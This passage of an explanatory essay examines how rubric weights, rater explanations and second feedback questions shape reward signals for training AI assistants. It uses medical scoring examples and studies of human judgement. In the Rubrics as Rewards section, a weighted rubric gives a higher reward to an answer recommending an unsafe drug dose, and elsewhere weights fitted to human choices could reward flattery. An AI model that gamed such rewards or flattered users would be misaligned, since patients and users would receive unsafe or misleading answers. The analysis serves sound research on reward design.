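HealthBench records much less about which conversations have higher stakes. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that every conversation counts equally in the overall score. A note about mildly raised blood pressure therefore counts as much as the bleeding emergency.

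The treatment of negative scores also affects the average. Ravichandran and colleagues describe raising any negative conversation score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* describes limiting only the final average to between 0 and 1. If an assistant scores 0.68 in one conversation and −0.12 in another, its average is 0.34 by the first method and 0.28 by the second. The first method also gives a poor answer and a disastrous one the same score of zero if both were negative.

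### Rubrics as rewards

HealthBench measures finished models, but developers can also train on rubric scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for questions in medicine and science. Writing thousands of rubrics by hand would have been expensive, so they gave AI models a reference answer to each question and had them write the rubrics. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question. The AI models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers turned the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Another AI model then judged whether an answer met each criterion:

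reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table applies the weights to two invented answers. The first uses the formula and recommends all 780 mEq. The second is only "150 mEq over four hours".

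| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses the correct formula** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Recommends about 150 mEq** | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Explains why the first dose is partial** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shows the steps, then adjusts for safety** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Uses the patient's weight and test results** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
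| **Mentions the risk of overcorrection** | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The answer that recommends five times the safe dose gets the higher reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because in a weighted sum an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It describes an alternative in which an answer gets credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, makes some criteria non-negotiable, so that breaking one triggers a penalty score for that whole part of the rubric. If recommending a safe dose were non-negotiable, the first answer could not make up for its unsafe dose with correct arithmetic.

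Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model on several versions of the rubrics and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on an AI judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. The importance labels do not seem to have caused the improvement.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
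|---|---|
| **All criteria, with importance labels** | 37.2% |
| **All criteria, without importance labels** | 38.8% |
| **Without the pitfalls** | 37.2% |
| **Essential criteria only** | 34.9% |

Removing the labels did not lower the score, but keeping only the essential criteria did. The choice of criteria therefore seems to have mattered more than their weights. However, an AI model chose the labels and the researchers chose the numbers, so this is weak evidence about weights set by physicians.

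Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, including its labels, and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall and spared the researchers from choosing numerical weights. However, nobody could see how much weight the judge gave each criterion.

### How researchers choose the weights

Most rubric writers use their judgement. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, rubric writers give each item up to 10 points according to its "clinical and informational importance", so they must weigh one kind of importance against the other. The RUBAS researchers instead chose the weights for the main parts of their rubric by testing how different settings affected training. This shows which weights produce good results on the chosen tests, but whoever chooses the tests must still decide what is important.

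In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) get weights by asking an AI model which of two criteria matters more for a given prompt. They ask about every pair in both orders, and treat the two criteria as equal if the answers conflict. Otherwise, the criterion judged more important is meant to have a fixed multiple of the other's weight. The method enters these ratios in a table and calculates the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, a list of numbers that reproduces every ratio exactly if the comparisons are consistent. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the AI model repeats them.

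In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for the capital of France. One answer names Paris. The other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. Suppose the rubric's criteria are accuracy, a heading and a friendly closing, and the AI model decides that accuracy matters more than either of the other two, which matter equally.

| Ratio for each win | Weight of accuracy | Score for the correct answer | Score for the wrong answer |
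|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (equal weights)** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The AI model's comparisons are the same in every row. They show that accuracy matters more than a heading, but not how much more, which people decide when they choose the ratio. Choices between answers have the same limitation.

Yang and colleagues report that their weights consistently beat equal weights on six sets of comparisons and led to better models after training. They count a set of weights as successful if its ranking of answers matches people's preferences. If people preferred flattering answers, the most successful weights would be those that rewarded flattery. Testing weights against overall choices can therefore bring back the conflation that separate scores were meant to remove.

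Sometimes the weights hardly matter. In *ReFigBench* (2026), AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides and earn up to 100 points across five qualities. The researchers applied twelve sets of weights to existing scores, and the ranking of ten systems stayed almost the same each time (its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.95). This would be expected if systems that do well on one quality usually do well on the rest. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) reports that the relative weight of hard rules and broader principles made some difference in training but was not the main factor.

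A criterion's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that an AI judge may separate good and bad answers more sharply on some criteria than on others. For example, a judge might give 0.9 to answers that meet an accuracy criterion and 0.1 to answers that don't, but give 0.6 to answers that include a warning about side effects and 0.4 to answers that omit it. Even with equal weights, meeting the accuracy criterion would then add four times as much to the reward as including the warning.

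Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that a criterion's points reflect how much it should count, but not how well it distinguishes between the answers a model is currently giving. They use a method from educational testing to estimate how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. Average results across four datasets were 1.7 points higher than with ordinary training on rubric points. This may be a better way to learn from the available answers, but it measures how much a criterion reveals about quality, not how important the criterion is. A criterion that nearly every answer meets, such as safety in PRISM, reveals little even if it is important.

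### Raters who say which features mattered

The weights can also come from the people who make the choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two items was better and which features had mattered to the choice. Their main task was choosing mushrooms that differed in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The reward model scored each feature separately and combined the scores in a weighted sum. It learned from comparisons of whole mushrooms and of individual features, such as which mushroom had the better colour.

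The method also uses what people leave out of their explanations. If someone says they chose a mushroom because it contained less poison, they imply that height did not affect the choice. The method therefore copies the comparison with the two heights swapped, on the assumption that the person would still make the same choice.

| | Chosen mushroom | Rejected mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| **Original comparison** | Poison 0, height 1 | Poison 10, height 2 |
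| **Copy with heights swapped** | Poison 0, height 2 | Poison 10, height 1 |

The preferred mushroom is the shorter one in the original and the taller one in the copy, but it is the less poisonous one in both. The two records have opposite effects on the weight of height, so training on them moves that weight towards zero without any further questions to the person. If someone leaves out three features, the method can swap any combination of them, which gives seven extra comparisons.

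A quality that didn't matter in one comparison may still matter in others. Suppose a rater compares two safe answers and doesn't mention safety. If the method assumed that safety never mattered, it could make up a comparison in which the preferred answer is dangerous and still wins. Peng and colleagues made the more cautious assumption and swapped only the values present in the pair. Since both answers are safe, swapping their safety values changes nothing, and the method learns nothing false.

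In a behavioural experiment, 36 people each judged 30 pairs of mushrooms. A third only chose between mushrooms, a third also compared their features, and the rest did both and described which features mattered. Reward models trained on the descriptions and feature comparisons were more accurate than those trained on choices alone, especially when few features affected the reward. People who gave descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than people who only chose, and did not take significantly longer. Those who compared features without describing what mattered found the task harder, took longer and differed significantly in their reported frustration. With only 12 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in effort.

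The experiment's task was also easier than giving real feedback, because the researchers told participants how much each feature was worth and trained them to calculate the scores. The experiment therefore shows that people can communicate weights they have been given, but not that they know their own. PRISM participants had to rely on their own priorities, and their stated reasons had little relation to length.

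Peng and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions that people had written about flights. GPT-4 identified which of eight features each description mentioned, and the method again learned faster than it did from choices alone. Written answers would be more difficult because, as the researchers note, a computer can't swap the toxicity of two texts as easily as the heights of two mushrooms. Rewriting an answer to make it less toxic might also make it shorter or vaguer.

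### Rules drawn from people's reasons

A list of features limits what people can say, but if they explain their views in their own words, they can raise a criterion that the developer hadn't considered. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) turn such explanations into a constitution, a list of written principles for training an assistant.

One example shows why it helps to have raters explain their choices. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both answers politely ask what this means. The rater prefers the longer answer, explaining that the shorter one seemed a little snarky and dismissive. A developer who saw only the choice might conclude that the rater wanted more detail.

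The method uses two sources. Raters for HelpSteer2 had explained particular choices, and PRISM participants had described how they wanted AI to behave in general before they chatted with any models. The process works as follows:

1. An AI model rewrites each explanation or wish as one or more general principles.
2. A program groups similar principles, and the AI model summarises those at the centre of each group.
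3. For principles drawn from choices, an AI model checks how often each one would pick the answer that raters preferred. Principles that rarely apply lose marks.
4. For principles drawn from general wishes, the program favours groups whose members are most alike, as a rough sign of consensus.
5. The constitution takes half its principles from each source. In the study, this meant five from each.

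Overall choices affect the result again in step 3, because a principle scores well by predicting what raters picked. A principle that rarely decides between answers may therefore drop out, even if people consider it vital. The general wishes help fill this gap. Bell and colleagues searched both sources for words related to six themes.

| Theme | Reasons for particular choices (HelpSteer2) | General wishes (PRISM) |
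|---|---|---|
| **Directness** | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| **Factuality** | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| **Ethics** | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| **Safety** | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| **Fairness** | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| **Tone** | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Tone appeared in 25.5% of the general wishes but only 3.6% of the reasons for particular choices. Safety appeared in 10.7% of the wishes and 2.5% of the reasons. Bell and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention a principle when models already follow it.

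These figures come from different datasets and different people, so they do not show that having to choose changed anyone's priorities. HelpSteer2's raters compared two answers, while PRISM's participants described an ideal assistant. Counting words is also a crude measure. The list for tone includes "kind", which would match "any kind of question", and "harmful" counts towards ethics instead of safety. Longer texts are also more likely to include a listed word.

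Bell and colleagues compared their constitution with one that an earlier method produced from choices alone. Of 51 people in the United States, 41 preferred the new constitution for their own use and 10 preferred the old one. But another 50 people rated individual principles from the two constitutions and showed no clear preference for either set. People may care about what a constitution covers as a whole, which ratings of single principles cannot capture.

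The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They judged that 11% of responses from the model with the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other model. The two models differed little on tests of knowledge and social bias. The new constitution included people's reasons and their general wishes, while the old one had neither, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

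This constitution has no stated weights, unlike a rubric with points. During training, the researchers applied one randomly chosen principle at a time, so avoiding false or harmful information counted as much, on average, as matching a requested style. They also chose to take half the principles from each source. The criteria can therefore come from explanations while the developer still sets the weights.

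### Overlapping and missing criteria

Separate criteria can measure the same thing. In another example from Yang and colleagues, three criteria overlap, so an answer earns credit three times and outscores a more informative one. The haemophilia rubric similarly gives 10 points for calling for help and subtracts 10 for failing to, so that one action changes the score by 20 points. The physicians may have intended this, but anyone who read only the largest number in the rubric would underestimate the action's weight.

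Criteria can also overlap in people's judgements. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that scores on five supposedly distinct criteria correlated at 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts, and suggests that the criteria probably measured only two or three underlying qualities. If three of five equally weighted criteria all track thoroughness, thoroughness gets 60% of the weight instead of 20%. The same analysis found that each criterion still helped determine whether some attempts were acceptable, so none of them was useless.

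Developers can merge criteria that repeat each other or split one weight between them. Criteria that depend on other criteria need different treatment, because an answer that recommends the wrong dose might still earn points for explaining that dose clearly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a method that maps these dependencies and adjusts the criteria's scores before adding them up.

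Missing criteria are harder to spot than repeated ones. According to *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), repeated criteria produce a distinctive warning sign, but when criteria are missing, the remaining ones still each look fine on their own. A quality that nobody lists has a weight of zero, even if the listed weights add up to 1. An overall rating can help if the developer stores it separately. If raters keep preferring one of two answers with the same weighted score, they may be responding to something the rubric leaves out, which could be a serious omission or only a difference in length.

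### Who has the authority to set weights

Stating the weights lets readers ask who chose them and why. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set its points without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines and evidence. This method gives a clearer basis for saying that an answer should recommend a particular treatment, but guidelines are less likely to settle how much warmth should count when someone has just had a frightening diagnosis.

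Separate scores let a developer give different people authority over different qualities, whereas a single thumbs-up requires the same person to judge them all. A physician knows more than most users about the danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin, so it makes sense for physicians to decide how many points that warning is worth. They have no such advantage in deciding how chatty an assistant should be. Physicians could make certain warnings mandatory, and users could set the weights for tone and length, much as visitors to Tournesol use sliders to choose which videos to see.

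Collecting people's views does not by itself give a developer authority to act on them. Bell and colleagues stress that their method produces only a candidate constitution. The people whose words went into it never saw the finished principles, so its scores are not votes of support. The researchers recommend that developers ask those affected to discuss and ratify a constitution before using it, but they have not yet worked out a procedure for this. Weights would need the same scrutiny, since two groups could approve the same criteria and still disagree about whether accuracy or kindness should take priority when they conflict.

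## How to tell whether two signals are really separate

Two feedback questions can end up measuring the same judgement. Suppose a chatbot has a thumbs-up button and a second button labelled "This mattered". If people press both whenever they are pleased, the second set of votes repeats the first and doesn't measure importance. Developers can check for this in several ways.

| Test | What it needs | What would suggest a single judgement |
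|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | Both answers from the same people about the same items, with some questions asked twice | The two signals agree about as closely as repeated answers to one question, even after removing audience size and general quality |
| **Conflicting cases** | Many answers that are welcome but unimportant, or unwelcome but important | People rate these answers high on both questions or low on both |
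| **Changing one quality** | Two versions of an answer that differ only in something that should affect one signal | Both signals move |
| **Predicting later choices** | A record of what people did afterwards | The second signal adds nothing to predictions from the first |

### Correlation and what distorts it

Audience size alone could make value and agreement scores rise together on the EA Forum, so a developer should compare individual people's votes on the same item instead of totals. Even then, general quality can link the two signals. Suppose liking and importance each correlate at 0.7 with how well written an answer is. They would then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other even if nothing else connected them. If the actual correlation is 0.60, the partial correlation, which is what remains after removing quality, is much smaller:

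(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.22

The measure of quality should come from people other than the rater, as it did in the PRISM analysis by Chen and colleagues. If the developer used the rater's own overall score, removing it would also remove much of what that rater liked.

Random error has the opposite effect and can make one judgement look like two. If people's answers to each question contain unrelated errors, the expected correlation is:

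observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

A question's reliability is the correlation between people's answers when they answer it twice. If two questions ask about the same judgement and each has a reliability of 0.6, their answers will correlate at only 0.6. A developer seeing this might wrongly conclude that people were making two different judgements. To avoid this mistake, the developer has to measure reliability by asking some people the same question again.

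### The same person on another occasion

People's answers can change a lot between occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where someone had rated nearly identical content more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

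The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, answers people give when they have no real opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences people form on the spot, for example when a neutral answer about a celebrity seems balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. These labels are interpretations. PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side, so a plain greeting may have looked better next to three bad replies than next to three good ones.

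Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters raters to reduce noise could therefore also remove the more lenient opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

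People also change their answers to questions they probably take seriously. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over several days. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and on average, participants changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time. Answers were least stable when each patient had several advantages over the other.

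The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to see whether the weights changed. Some participants came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them, while others changed the weights of many features. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether a person's weights changed because they had reconsidered what was fair or because they were tired.

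Asking people the same question more than once shows how stable their answers are, but not what those answers measure. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else. Someone who presses "This mattered" every time they like an answer can be just as consistent, even though the button is meant to record importance.

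### Cases where liking and importance conflict

Ratings of liking and importance may correlate strongly only because the two seldom conflict in the answers people see. To find out whether people can separate them, a developer needs answers that should score differently on each, such as the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen or the joke about the cat.

Ordinary feedback may contain too few unwelcome but important answers for a precise estimate. If they make up 2% of 1,000 rated answers, there are only 20. If people mark 15 of those as important, the rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. With 200 such answers and the same rate, the interval narrows to about 68% to 81%.

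The developer can deliberately add cases where liking and importance conflict. Someone other than the raters should decide which cases are important, such as a pharmacist for drug warnings, because otherwise the developer would be checking the raters' answers against themselves. Selecting for conflict will make the correlation between liking and importance lower in this sample than in ordinary chats. The sample can therefore show whether people can tell the two apart, but not how often they differ.

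### Changing one quality at a time

An experiment can provide stronger evidence because the developer controls what differs. One group of raters could see the bleeding warning in a friendly tone, and another could see the same facts in a curt tone. If the two signals are separate, the friendly version should get more likes but the same importance ratings.

If raters call the friendly warning more important, the likely explanation is a halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) demonstrated it by showing 118 students one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. His accent was the same in both, yet students generally denied that liking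 or disliking him had affected how they rated it.

Both signals can change together even when people keep them separate. If one version of an answer includes the bleeding warning and the other leaves it out, raters may prefer the first because the warning matters. Changing the tone is a clearer test, since tone should not affect whether the warning deserves attention. The test also needs enough raters to detect a small effect, because finding no difference among ten people is only weak evidence that none exists.

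Developers can reduce the halo effect by putting each question to a different group of people. One group's liking for an answer then can't affect the other group's importance ratings, although a well-written answer may still impress both groups.

### Whether importance predicts later choices

If people judge importance separately from liking, their importance votes should help predict something that liking does not. A developer could record whether users saved an answer, returned to it or followed its advice, then predict these actions from thumbs-up votes alone. If adding the importance votes improves the predictions for new users, those votes contain information that the thumbs-up votes lack.

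The result depends on what the developer tries to predict. Importance ratings did not help Rohrer and Schmukle predict overall life satisfaction, but ratings of a drug warning's importance might predict who phones a pharmacist.

Political scientists have long disagreed about a similar test. If people vote on the issues they call important, their opinion on an issue should predict their vote better when they say the issue matters to them. Krosnick (1988) found this pattern in surveys from the 1968, 1980 and 1984 American presidential campaigns. But Niemi and Bartels (1985) had found that weighting issues by stated importance barely improved predictions. Leeper and Robison (2020) sided with the sceptics in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, whose subtitle refers to the "insignificant role" of issue importance in voting decisions.

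A weak result could occur even if people were right about what matters to them. If both candidates promise to protect pensions, a voter who cares deeply about pensions has no reason to prefer either on that issue. Safety may have had little influence on choices in PRISM for the same reason. A strong result can also mislead, because some voters may call an issue important, or change their opinion on it, after hearing a candidate they already support discuss it. Randomly varying the positions of hypothetical candidates would remove both problems.

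### Comparing reported weights with recovered ones

Criterion weights need a different test, because people may state their priorities sincerely without knowing what drives their judgements. In judgement analysis, researchers show someone many cases with varying features and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce that person's judgements. They then compare these weights with the ones the person reports.

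The kidney study shows how to recover the weights. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children and the years of life the patient would gain from a transplant. One of the models that Keswani and colleagues used was a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = sum of each feature's weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.3 to each child. Patient A would gain 10 more years than patient B but has two fewer children. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the model predicts a 60% chance that this person chooses A. Participants who finished all five sessions also ranked the features by how much each had influenced them, so the researchers could compare the two sets of weights.

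In a review of earlier research of this kind, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reported that people tend to overestimate the weight they give to minor features and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Three features usually accounted for more than 80% of the predictable variation in a person's judgements. Someone who says they considered eight things may therefore have relied mostly on three.

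In another paper from 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their judgements with plausible theories about what should have influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. The order of two answers could similarly have influenced a rater who says they chose one for its accuracy.

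Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) combined results for 249 judgement tasks from 86 articles and found an average correlation of 0.56 between people's judgements and what they were trying to judge. This correlation measures accuracy, not whether people know how they reach their judgements. A doctor can diagnose an illness well without being able to say how much weight they give each symptom.

Reported and recovered weights can differ because people don't know their own weights well, because they judge inconsistently, or because researchers measure the wrong features, as may have happened with PRISM. A person who is wrong about their own weights may still tell the developer something useful. If they say accuracy should matter most but keep rewarding length, they might prefer an assistant trained to prioritize accuracy.

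### Ranking the same advice twice

A simpler test is to ask people to rank the same answers twice, with a different question each time. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Gives Advice*, using posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. The raters had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources. They ranked four replies to each post by overall effectiveness, then ranked them again while imagining that the poster followed the advice consistently for the next few months.

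In the first study, 161 raters compared two Reddit comments with advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models did about equally well on the first question. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the second, but the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Both models beat the Reddit comments on each question, and their lead was larger when raters thought about the long term.

The second study had 49 raters and used edited versions of the top Reddit comments and of GPT-4o's advice. An AI model made all the edits, either on its own or following suggestions from raters in the first study. The order changed more than it had in the first study.

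| Advice | Place overall | Place for long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Reddit comment, edited by AI alone** | 1 | 3 |
| **GPT-4o's advice, edited by AI alone** | 2 | 1 |
| **GPT-4o's advice, edited using raters' suggestions** | 3 | 2 |
| **Reddit comment, edited using raters' suggestions** | 4 | 4 |

Four items form six pairs, and two of those pairs reversed order. Kumar and colleagues report no significance test for this change, so it could be due to chance. Averages across raters also can't show how many individuals changed their minds, since opposite changes cancel out. The researchers could measure this by counting the pairs each rater reversed and comparing that count with how many pairs raters reverse when they answer the *same* question twice.

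Raters always answered the question about overall quality first. Some may have kept their second ranking close to the first to save effort, while others may have changed it because they thought a second question called for a different answer. Randomising the order of the questions would help. Both questions measured endorsement, because raters judged how good the advice was over different periods. The study therefore suggests that thinking about consequences can change what people endorse, but it did not measure whether raters thought the advice deserved attention or how much they thought was at stake.

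### How wording and training change a signal

The question people are asked can affect which of their values their choices express, even when those values stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants learned these point values and then chose between pairs of short paths.

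A person could judge a path by the points the vehicle had collected so far, or by how close its moves were to the best possible ones. These standards can conflict. A path that picks up two coins while wandering away from the goal may have more points so far than one that heads straight for the goal, even though its moves are worse. The researchers tried several ways to steer people towards one standard or the other.

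| Method | People per condition | Shift towards points so far | Shift towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Showing the relevant number beside each path** | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| **Teaching the standard first** | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| **Teaching it in one game, then using another** | 10 | Yes | No |
| **Changing only the question** | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect. Participants in the control groups already tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions, so asking about decision-making had less room to change the answers.

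Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider where each path was likely to lead, including good or bad luck on the way, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Teaching also has drawbacks. People who learned to judge decisions in one game and then moved to another reported more trouble focusing and following the method than people who had learned to count points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired the first group.

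These groups were small, and paths on a grid are much simpler than chatbot answers. But everyone had learned the same point values, so the groups probably didn't want different things. A developer who changes "Which answer is better?" to "Which answer would matter more to the user?" should therefore treat the two sets of choices as different signals and avoid pooling them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their judgements when they believed an AI system would learn from those judgements, so raters' beliefs about how their votes will be used may also affect how they vote.

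Training raters could make liking and importance easier to separate. If a developer teaches raters that "important" means "could affect someone's health, money or safety", they may stop using the word for answers they enjoyed. But the importance signal would then partly reflect the developer's definition instead of the raters' own view of what matters.

### What a second question costs

Careful feedback takes time. Kumar and colleagues' first group of raters needed a median of about 21 minutes to judge the replies to two posts, though that included rating six qualities of each reply and suggesting improvements. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, sessions took about 22 minutes on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The researchers waited until the end of the fifth session to ask how much each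 feature had mattered, so those answers came from the 11% who completed every session.

People may also leave a second question unanswered. In PRISM conversations on topics they chose themselves, participants marked the questions about values as not applicable 21% of the time and those about diversity of viewpoints 19% of the time. Recording these answers as zero importance would be a mistake, because someone who reasonably finds values irrelevant to a conversation about pasta might care a great deal about them in one about abortion.

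Blank answers are harder to interpret. If users answer the optional importance question mainly when they are delighted or angry, the ratings will leave out most ordinary chats. The developer can look for this bias by comparing the thumbs votes of people who answered the question with those of people who skipped it.

Importance ratings may also bunch near the top of the scale, as many did in PRISM. The ratings for helpfulness had a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 26 for values. When nearly everyone gives a rating close to 100, small random differences make up more of the variation. The ratings may then correlate weakly with liking because they hardly vary, and a developer could mistake the weak correlation for evidence of a separate judgement. Fixed budgets and best-worst choices spread the ratings out, but they take more effort.

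The developer can ask the second question for only a random sample of answers. If the question takes five seconds, asking it a million times takes nearly 1,400 hours, while asking it for 5% of those answers takes about 70. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest repeating only a small subset of items to check consistency, though they say nobody yet knows how small that subset can be. A random sample will contain few unwelcome warnings, so the developer would need to add more of them and keep their results separate from those of the random sample.
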